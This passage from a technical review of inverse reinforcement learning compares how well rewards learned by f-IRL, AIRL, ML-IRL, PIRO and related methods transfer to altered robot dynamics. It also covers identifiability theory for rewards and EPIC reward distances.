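Both methods pass this re-optimization test, and f-IRL's advantage on the ant nearly disappears. The policy that maximum-entropy IRL trained alongside its reward scored 0.54, but a new policy trained on that reward scored 0.79. So unreliable policy training, rather than a bad reward, probably caused the low imitation score. AIRL's reward scored −0.03 on HalfCheetah, the only robot Ni and colleagues tested it on.

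For the transfer test, they used the ant with two disabled legs:

| What the disabled ant receives | True return |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL reward | 145.5 |
| f-IRL reward | 141.1 |
| AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| GAIL's trained policy | −29.9 |

The three learned rewards all reach 41% to 46% of what the true reward achieves, with f-IRL slightly behind maximum-entropy IRL. With both methods, the ant learned to move forwards on its two healthy legs.

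These numbers come from more than one experiment. The AIRL and GAIL results come from Fu and colleagues' paper, and the true-reward figure is identical to the one reported there. That paper used TRPO, whereas the f-IRL and maximum-entropy results used SAC. The GAIL figure appears to be a copying error, because −29.9 was GAIL's score in the maze and its score on the disabled ant was −58.8. The error doesn't affect the comparison between rewards.

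An appendix gives a much better score of 232.5 for f-IRL, but this is the best single run, with up to 50 demonstrations. The other scores in that comparison are unchanged from the main table, so the comparison does not show that f-IRL transfers better than maximum-entropy IRL.

### Why did AIRL score near zero?

Ni and colleagues' version of state-only AIRL made almost no progress on three of the four robots, even after "tremendous tuning". The method had done much better in Fu and colleagues' own experiments. Too few demonstrations can't be the main cause, since AIRL did no better with 16 than with one.

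The biggest difference is the policy optimizer. Fu and colleagues used TRPO, which trains on fresh data, while Ni and colleagues used SAC, which reuses old data. AIRL did work in *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which paired it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO that also trains on fresh data. AIRL's policy reached the goal in 96% of attempts with a simulated robot arm, but the task lasted at most 20 steps and came with 100 demonstrations, so it was probably easier than walking.

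SAC alone can't explain the failure either, because the reverse-KL version of f-MAX worked moderately well with SAC in the same benchmark. Unlike AIRL, that version has no separate potential and doesn't use the action probability in its classifier. This fits Orsini and colleagues' finding that the action probability hurts imitation mainly with SAC.

Ni and colleagues may also have hurt AIRL's results by giving its entropy bonus a weight of 1, compared with 0.2 for f-IRL. A bonus that large could keep the policy close to random early in training, when the learned reward is still small. According to Kang, AIRL also inherits more general problems from generative adversarial networks. Its training can fail to converge, collapse onto a narrow set of behaviours, or settle at a suboptimal solution. Nobody has isolated the cause by running Ni and colleagues' version with TRPO, so AIRL's zeros are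 stronger evidence that it is fragile than that it can't learn good rewards.

### Later reruns of f-IRL

f-IRL has no convergence guarantee and learns only state-based rewards. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, address both limitations with a method called ML-IRL. It raises the reward along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along the policy's, as maximum-entropy IRL does, but takes only one policy improvement step between reward updates. The reward can depend on actions.

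For this to work, the reward must change slowly enough for the policy to stay close to optimal. Zeng and colleagues prove that with suitably small reward steps, both the policy's average distance from the optimal one and the average squared gradient of the likelihood shrink in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, ML-IRL finds the best weights. With a neural network, the proof guarantees only that the gradient approaches zero.

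In their transfer test on the disabled ant, training on f-IRL's reward gave a score of 156, compared with 188 for ML-IRL's state-only reward and 320 for the true reward. They took AIRL's score of 130.3 from Fu and colleagues. Training each method directly on the disabled ant with the healthy ant's demonstrations raised the scores to 189 for f-IRL and 222 for ML-IRL.

Three years later, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) published a larger comparison in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*. They kept f-IRL's original settings except for the batch size and number of training steps, which they made the same for all methods. The table compares f-IRL's one-demonstration results from all three papers, as fractions of the expert's return. The 2020 results are for the forward-KL version, and the last column shows ML-IRL's results from the 2025 comparison.

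| Robot | f-IRL, 2020 | f-IRL, 2022 rerun | f-IRL, 2025 rerun | ML-IRL, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Walker | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Ant | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.91 |

The 2022 rerun roughly confirms the original results, but in the 2025 rerun f-IRL failed on every robot. Chen, Zou and colleagues don't explain the failure, which could come from the shared training budget or from a mistake in the rerun. Either way, it's hard to reconcile with Ni and colleagues' claim that f-IRL needs little tuning, and it resembles what happened to AIRL in their own experiments.

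The 2025 paper's method, PIRO, tries to prevent unstable training by limiting how far the reward can move in one update. The paper derives a lower bound on the likelihood of the demonstrations after an update, and the bound gets worse as the largest change in reward increases. If each update maximizes this bound and the policy is always optimal, the likelihood never falls. The bound is too conservative for practical use, so PIRO adjusts the limit during training. It matched or slightly exceeded the expert's return on Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah, and reached 93% of it on Hopper.

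There is less evidence about PIRO's reward. On a 7 × 7 grid, PIRO closely recovered the true reward, which was the negative distance to the goal. For the transfer test, Chen, Zou and colleagues added wind to a simulated spacecraft landing task, and new policies had to land the craft. Most of the illustrated landings succeeded, but the paper gives no scores and doesn't compare PIRO with other methods on this test, so we can't tell whether it transfers better than f-IRL or ML-IRL.

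Chen, Zou and colleagues also claim that forward-KL f-IRL follows the same gradient as maximum likelihood, up to a constant factor. This is true of one-step problems such as the two doors, but in their general proof they confuse covariance within a trajectory with covariance over all states. In one counterexample, an agent goes first to room a or b. Room a leads only to c, while b leads to c or d. With zero reward, the soft-optimal policy takes each of the three routes equally often. If the expert always goes through a and then c, maximum likelihood raises the reward of a by 0.667 times the step size and the reward of c by 0.333 times. Forward KL between state marginals raises them by 0.417 and 0.333 times the step size, so the two gradients point in different directions.

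### Starting somewhere new

A stationary reward can still be useless in places the demonstrations don't cover. Szot and colleagues set a task in which a point had to reach the centre of a square within five steps. They gave each method four demonstrations, then trained new policies on each frozen reward, starting from the original positions and from new ones. The table gives the average final distance from the goal.

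| Reward | Original starting positions | New starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, Jensen-Shannon | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, exact | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.04 |

f-IRL passes the ordinary re-optimization test but does worst of these four from new positions. AIRL's result varied a lot between its three runs, while f-IRL's was consistently poor. The methods other than BC-IRL gave high rewards along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low rewards elsewhere, so a new policy that started off those paths had nothing to guide it. f-IRL's gradient can't correct this, because it contains no information about states that neither the policy nor the expert visits.

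The rewards may still have specified the right goal. With three times as much training, a new policy on AIRL's reward got within 0.08 of the goal. Szot and colleagues don't report results from longer training for f-IRL, but its low score could also come from a reward that is hard to optimize.

BC-IRL updates the policy on the current reward, measures how far the new policy's actions are from the expert's, and differentiates through the update to improve the reward. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward has to be informative away from the demonstrations. The method needs the expert's actions and a reinforcement learning algorithm whose updates can be differentiated, which rules out SAC. With the widest range of goals for the robot arm to reach, new policies trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for those trained on AIRL's.

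### Matching distributions without an adversary

Removing the adversarial game doesn't by itself produce a reusable reward. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes each state by a list of learned features and compares the expert's expected discounted total of each feature with the policy's. It uses the differences directly as the reward's weights, so it needs no classifier. Like f-IRL, the method needs only the expert's states, so it suits videos and motion-capture recordings. With one demonstration, it beat competing methods by 16% in average normalized return on ten control tasks.

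But these weights shrink to zero as the policy matches the expert. In the two-door problem, if the features indicate which room the agent is in, a random policy gets a reward of 0.231 in y and −0.231 in x. Forward-KL f-IRL with a step size of 1 would change its rewards by exactly these amounts. f-IRL adds each difference to a lasting reward, whereas Jain and colleagues use each difference to improve the policy and then replace that difference with a new one.

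The newest alternative, *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), learns a reward entirely from recorded data, without matching state distributions or alternating between reward and policy. The method first trains a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into an expert-like action in small steps. This model estimates the slope of log π_E with respect to the action. For a soft-optimal expert, this slope is proportional to the slope of Q, so the method can reconstruct Q, then V, and then the reward as Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state.

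Training was two to three times as fast as with the fastest competing methods in most settings, and the rewards were at least comparable on navigation and manipulation tasks. The method needs the expert's actions, which must be continuous. The old ambiguity also remains, because the slopes determine Q only up to an arbitrary amount in each state, and adding such an amount changes the reward by potential-based shaping. Chen, Zhang and colleagues estimate this amount in a separate stage, but the expert's action probabilities do not depend on it.

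State-based rewards remain the usual choice when transfer is the aim. *ConTraIRL* (2026) considers combinations of dynamics and goals absent from training. Its comparisons include a state-only version of AIRL and a successor-feature method, both of which receive the dynamics and the goal as context. They also include a method trained for robustness across several sets of dynamics, to test whether robustness alone is enough for a new combination.

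## When a learned reward transfers: theory and later tests

Changing the objective made little difference on the disabled ant, where the rewards learned by AIRL, maximum-entropy IRL and f-IRL all fell well short of the true reward. The demonstrations may not contain enough information to determine the reward, or the learned reward may be adequate but the reinforcement learning algorithm optimizes it poorly.

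Theorists have largely worked out the first possibility for problems with finitely many states. Demonstrations from one environment leave much of the reward undetermined, but adding demonstrations from a second, sufficiently different environment usually determines it. Two papers from 2024 argue for the second possibility, and their experiments support it better than their theory does.

### What one expert in one environment reveals

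Suppose we know everything that demonstrations could ever tell us, namely the expert's exact action probabilities in every state and the exact dynamics T(s′|s, a). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which rewards would still be possible. They assume finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a soft-optimal expert whose entropy bonus has a known weight, taken as 1 here. Pick any function v(s) whatsoever. Exactly one reward makes the expert's policy soft-optimal and has v as its soft value function:

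r(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

with the sum running over next states.

Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries. The expert's probabilities add up to one in each state, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n degrees of freedom, one for each v(s).

The formula also works in the two-door problem, because every episode there ends after two steps. Setting v to the true values (0 at x, 1 at y and 1.313 at s) gives the true reward. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the log-probabilities that unrestricted AIRL learned. Setting v(x) = 5 and v(y) = 0 describes someone who loves room x but finds door L 6 units less pleasant than door R, so they usually go to y anyway. All three rewards explain the demonstrations perfectly, but only the first leads a new policy to prefer the correct door after a swap.

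AIRL addresses this by assuming that r* depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that this assumption determines the reward up to a constant exactly when, for every non-constant function of the state, the function's expected value at the next step depends on the action in at least one state.

In deterministic environments this condition reduces to AIRL's decomposability. Cao and colleagues criticize Fu and colleagues for not stating precisely what role the actions play in it. They also extend the result to random environments in which every state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states. If each door leads to its usual room only 80% of the time and to the other room otherwise, the expert's log-odds of taking R fall from 1 to 0.6. Anyone who knows these probabilities can divide the log-odds by 0.6, the difference between 80% and 20%, to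 recover the true difference between the rooms. If each door led to either room with equal probability, the expert would choose at random and reveal nothing about that difference.

AIRL may not find the reward even when the data determine it. With misdirecting doors, state-only AIRL has to give both doors the same f whenever they lead to the same room. AIRL's equilibrium requires f to equal log π_E, but it can't, because the expert's log-probabilities for the two doors differ.

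### What a second expert adds

The other remedy is to observe experts that have the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. Cao and colleagues prove that two soft-optimal experts determine the reward up to a constant if these differ enough that no shaping term produced by a non-constant potential in one environment can also be produced by a non-constant potential in the other.

In the two-door problem, let w be the reward of room y minus that of room x, and let δ be the reward for using door L minus that for using door R. The expert's log-odds of taking R are w − δ in the original layout and −w − δ after the swap. Watching both gives

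w − δ = 1
−w − δ = −1.

Adding the equations gives δ = 0, so w = 1. Changing the discount factor also works. If an expert in the original layout discounts the next step by one half, its log-odds are 0.5w − δ = 0.5, and subtracting this from the first equation gives w = 1 again.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a matrix rank test. For each of the two environments, they stack the matrices I − γT_a for all actions a, where T_a contains the transition probabilities for action a. They put the two stacks side by side. The experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the combined matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is one less than the number of unknown values, 2|S|, because the constant remains undetermined. In 100 random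 trials with 18 states and five actions, the rank condition held every time.

When two experts differ only in their discount factors, the test is the same as the one for recovering a state-only reward from a single expert. So wherever one expert's behaviour determines a state-only reward, adding a second expert with a different discount factor would determine even a reward that depends on actions. Applying this to human demonstrators would require knowing how much each of them discounts the future.

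A deadline can serve a similar purpose, because an expert with two steps left weighs the future differently from one with twenty. Cao and colleagues show that one expert can be enough if the reward stays the same over time, the final reward is known, and we can see how the policy changes as the deadline approaches. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, d + 1 steps are enough. AIRL can't use this approach because its policy and reward don't depend on the time remaining.

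Some parts of a reward can't be learned however many experts we watch. For example, if the weather affects the reward but nobody's actions affect the weather, we can't learn from anyone's behaviour how much they enjoy sunshine. Rolland and colleagues prove a general version of this, and also show that a reward can transfer without being fully recovered. A reward learned in two environments is guaranteed to work in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would tell us nothing more about the reward.

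Rolland and colleagues tested this on a windy 10 × 10 grid, where the state includes the current wind direction. The behaviour of four experts who had faced different mixtures of winds was not enough to determine the true reward, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new mixture. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, two experts gave a matrix of rank 552, short of the 799 needed for full recovery. The recovered reward still predicted the expert's behaviour when productivity was far more volatile. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities from the firm's accounts, the same kind of data determined it exactly.

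### Two environments that are nearly the same

These theorems assume that we know the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how poorly a learned reward can transfer when we know those policies only approximately.

The example has two rooms, 0 and 1, and two actions. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it is in room 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the first environment, the agent's next room is room 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does, so the expert acts at random. The second environment is the same except that this probability is 0.25, and one action in room 0 raises it to 0.25 + β, where β is small.

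Rolland and colleagues' rank condition holds for any positive β. But with β = 0.04, the expert chooses that action 49.1% of the time, and an expert with the opposite reward would choose it 50.9% of the time. The difference from 50% would reach two standard errors only after roughly 12,000 observed choices in room 0. With less data, an algorithm could easily return the true reward with its sign reversed.

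Now take a third environment, in which one action in room 0 stays there and the other leads to room 1, which has no exit. A soft-optimal agent with the true reward leaves room 0 with probability 0.79 at each step. With the reversed reward, the probability is 0.04. The mistake costs 4.81 out of about 16.2 in discounted return, entropy bonuses included. (The paper's formula for the third environment appears to have the two rooms the wrong way round, since only the version described here reproduces its figure of 4.81.)

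Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. Each environment has a set of shaping terms that its expert's behaviour can't reveal. Constants belong to every such set. The angle θ measures how close the two sets come to sharing anything else. Suppose the learned reward makes both experts optimal to within ε. Then a policy trained on it under any dynamics is optimal for r* to within

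ε / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ depend on the problem. The theorem assumes finitely many states, a form of regularization such as the entropy bonus, and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. When θ is small, halving it makes the guarantee about four times weaker.

They also prove that, with one expert, a reward learned in one environment transfers approximately to others whose hidden shaping terms are close to those of the first. With two experts, similarity hurts transfer instead.

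The constants in these bounds can be very large: with a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and an entropy weight of 1, one factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. So the theorems explain the direction of an effect better than its size. In a grid where one expert faced north wind and the other east wind, stronger wind increased the angle and improved both recovery and transfer, as predicted.

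### More varied demonstrations against a better method

Villin and colleagues developed an algorithm that chooses the dynamics in which to request demonstrations. They compared methods on 1,000 sets of dynamics that none had trained on. The problems were random, with 20 states and five actions, and each method received 100 expert trajectories. The training dynamics came from a set of ten. In one version of the experiment, all ten differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other, some were near-duplicates and others were very unusual. The table gives the worst loss of return on the unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

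| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, dynamics chosen by the algorithm | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one fixed dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one fixed dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL, one fixed dynamics | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Using ten evenly varied environments instead of one cut the loss by more than 80% without changing the IRL objective. A reward learned in one environment transferred slightly worse than a copy of the expert's policy. The theory gives no particular reason to expect this reward to transfer, because it could depend on actions and had no separate potential.

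GAIL did worst in both versions. Villin and colleagues, who did not test AIRL, count GAIL as an IRL method and trained new policies on its reward, as they did for the other IRL methods. Its poor score fits the earlier observation that its classifier stops being informative once the policy matches the expert.

In a second experiment, the algorithm could choose among 100 mazes, and it often picked ones where the agent couldn't reach any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary squares all have the same reward. With 20 trajectories, the algorithm did as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. Its guarantee for new dynamics still includes an error that more data can't remove. This error comes from any part of the reward that matters under the new dynamics but isn't revealed by any of the available environments.

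### Is the reinforcement learning algorithm at fault?

AIRL learns from only one expert in one environment, so it depends on the state-only assumption and on favourable dynamics. Two 2024 papers with overlapping authors, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the dynamics are nearly always favourable and that AIRL's failures come from the algorithm that trains the policy.

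Zhang and colleagues propose a test of the dynamics to replace decomposability. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, I the identity matrix, and |S| the number of states. They claim that, as the discount factor approaches 1, AIRL can recover a disentangled reward if and only if P − I has rank |S| − 1. This rank means that the expert eventually settles into a single group of states, rather than into one of several groups that it cannot leave.

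Nobody knows P for a simulated robot, so in the second paper Zhang and colleagues treat it as random. They draw each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible set of next-state probabilities equally likely. With many states, P is then close to a matrix whose entries are all 1/|S|. Subtracting the identity from that matrix leaves one singular value of 0 and makes all the others 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that subtracting the identity from the random P also leaves one singular value of exactly 0, and that with high probability the others differ from 1 by an amount that shrinks roughly as |S| to the power −1/4. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states were consistent with this. A matrix's rank is the number of its non-zero singular values, so they conclude that the rank condition holds comfortably in large environments, including those with a few obstacles.

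But the rank condition does not guarantee recovery. Gleave and Toyer's checkerboard robot satisfies it, because the robot makes every move with some probability and so never gets trapped. Yet the robot behaves the same with or without a fixed bonus on all white squares. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's first environment also satisfies the condition, even though the true reward and its opposite produce the same behaviour there.

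The condition isn't necessary either. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the middle state leads to all three and the outer two lead only to themselves. P − I then has rank 1 instead of 2. If the environment picks the next state at random, the reward is indeed undetermined. But if the expert picks it, using three actions with deterministic results, the environment is decomposable and AIRL's theorem applies. P is the same in both cases because it averages over the actions. The proof fails because it sets the difference between the learned and true rewards to zero when solving its equations, which assumes the result.

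The random matrices are also unlike a maze because they let the agent jump from any state to any other in one step. On a ring of 100 squares where the agent steps left or right with equal probability, the smallest non-zero singular value of P − I is about 0.002, far below 1.

### Learning with PPO, retraining with SAC

Both papers recommend learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC, but they give different reasons for not using SAC to learn the reward.

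*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives an extra term in the reward that AIRL learns with SAC, proportional to the expected value of log π_E at the next state. This term depends on the expert's policy in the training environment, so it could interfere with transfer. But the derivation gives the learner an entropy bonus and the expert none. If that expert has a single best action in each state, the term is zero because log 1 = 0. If the expert is instead soft-optimal, as AIRL assumes, the bonus appears on both sides of the equation and cancels.

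The second paper points to variance, since using importance weights to correct for SAC's reuse of old data makes updates noisier. But standard SAC doesn't use these weights, so the calculation describes a different algorithm.

The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues tried all four combinations of PPO and SAC for learning the reward and training the new policy. They tested three transfers between mazes with different barriers and two from the ordinary ant, one to an ant with disabled legs and one to an ant with legs twice the normal length. In all five, learning the reward with PPO and training the new policy with SAC came close to the performance of SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Both papers report the gains as learning curves over five seeds, without final returns, so the gains are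 hard to compare with the percentages from earlier experiments.

Two of these combinations start from a reward learned with PPO and differ only in the algorithm that trains the new policy on it. SAC did better than PPO, which suggests that part of AIRL's original shortfall on the disabled ant came from poor optimization of a usable reward. The result also doesn't seem to depend on a lucky stopping point, since rewards frozen at six different points late in training all transferred well.

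AIRL with SAC imitated the expert better than AIRL with PPO but learned a worse reward, although the imitation and transfer tests used mostly different tasks. On four simulated robots, it learned faster and nearly matched the expert. Zhang and colleagues updated the policy several times for each update of the classifier, which may be why they avoided the near-zero scores that AIRL with SAC had in the f-IRL experiments.

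It's less clear why. PPO and SAC differ in their use of old data, their entropy bonus and much else. The first paper also tried TD3, which reuses old data but has no entropy bonus. TD3's results in the maze varied too much between seeds to test the entropy explanation.

It is also unclear which reward Zhang and colleagues transferred. The algorithm in their paper transfers log D − log(1 − D), not g alone. This quantity includes the learned potential and the old policy's action probabilities, and it is zero everywhere at AIRL's equilibrium. Either the experiments used a different reward, or training stopped while the classifier could still distinguish the policy from the expert.

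The experiments show that AIRL can learn a transferable reward in tasks where others had reported failure, and that the choice of policy optimizer matters a great deal. They don't show that AIRL's design works in general, because a state-only reward still can't penalize effort, and AIRL can't recover parts of the reward that a single environment doesn't reveal.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

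Transfer tests measure a reward only indirectly, through a policy's return. The reversed reward in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example would pass any test in an environment where actions have no effect. When researchers know r*, they can compare the learned reward with it directly.

The best-known way to do this is the equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC), which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward r with

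C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)],

where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws from distributions that the researcher chooses. Shaping terms cancel in this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation between the two results over random transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − correlation)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites, such as the true and reversed rewards above.

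EPIC ignores shaping and multiplication by a positive number because neither changes which policy is optimal. *STARC* (2023) develops a general framework for distances of this kind. Each distance maps a reward to one representative of its group of equivalent rewards, rescales that representative, and measures how far apart the representatives are.

The two-door problem shows what EPIC can and can't detect. The table compares several learned rewards with r*, using samples in which s, x and y are equally frequent and the two actions are equally frequent.

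| Learned reward | EPIC distance from r* | Preferred door after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| r* plus shaping computed from the actual next state | 0 | Right |
| State-only, with the difference between rooms exaggerated to 2.38 | 0 | Right |
| Log-probabilities attached to the doors | 0.55 | Wrong |
| State-only, correct in both rooms, with an extra 5 at the start | 0.81 | Right |

EPIC distinguishes the first reward from the third, although both produce the expert's behaviour before the swap. It does not detect the exaggeration in the second reward, which matters for predicting how often a soft-optimal person will choose each room.

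The extra 5 in the last row is harmless here, but the distance is large because EPIC also includes transitions back to s, which never happen in this problem. If we draw states only from the two rooms, the distance falls to 0. A large distance can therefore mean that a reward would fail only under dynamics that are irrelevant to the problem.

Still, the 2020 paper proves that the EPIC distance limits how much return an optimal policy for the learned reward can lose, a guarantee that a return on one altered task does not provide. In the paper's experiments, which included rewards learned by AIRL, the distance also predicted the returns of policies trained on learned rewards, even in unseen environments.

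The original papers on EAIRL, PEMIRL, SMILe, f-MAX and f-IRL don't report EPIC or STARC distances. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) uses EPIC, but as a training penalty that steers the distances between rewards towards chosen targets. Villin and colleagues measured the error in their learned rewards up to an added constant, which is stricter than EPIC because it counts differences due to shaping as error. The standard maze and ant tasks have known rewards, so researchers could compute such distances for the older methods too.
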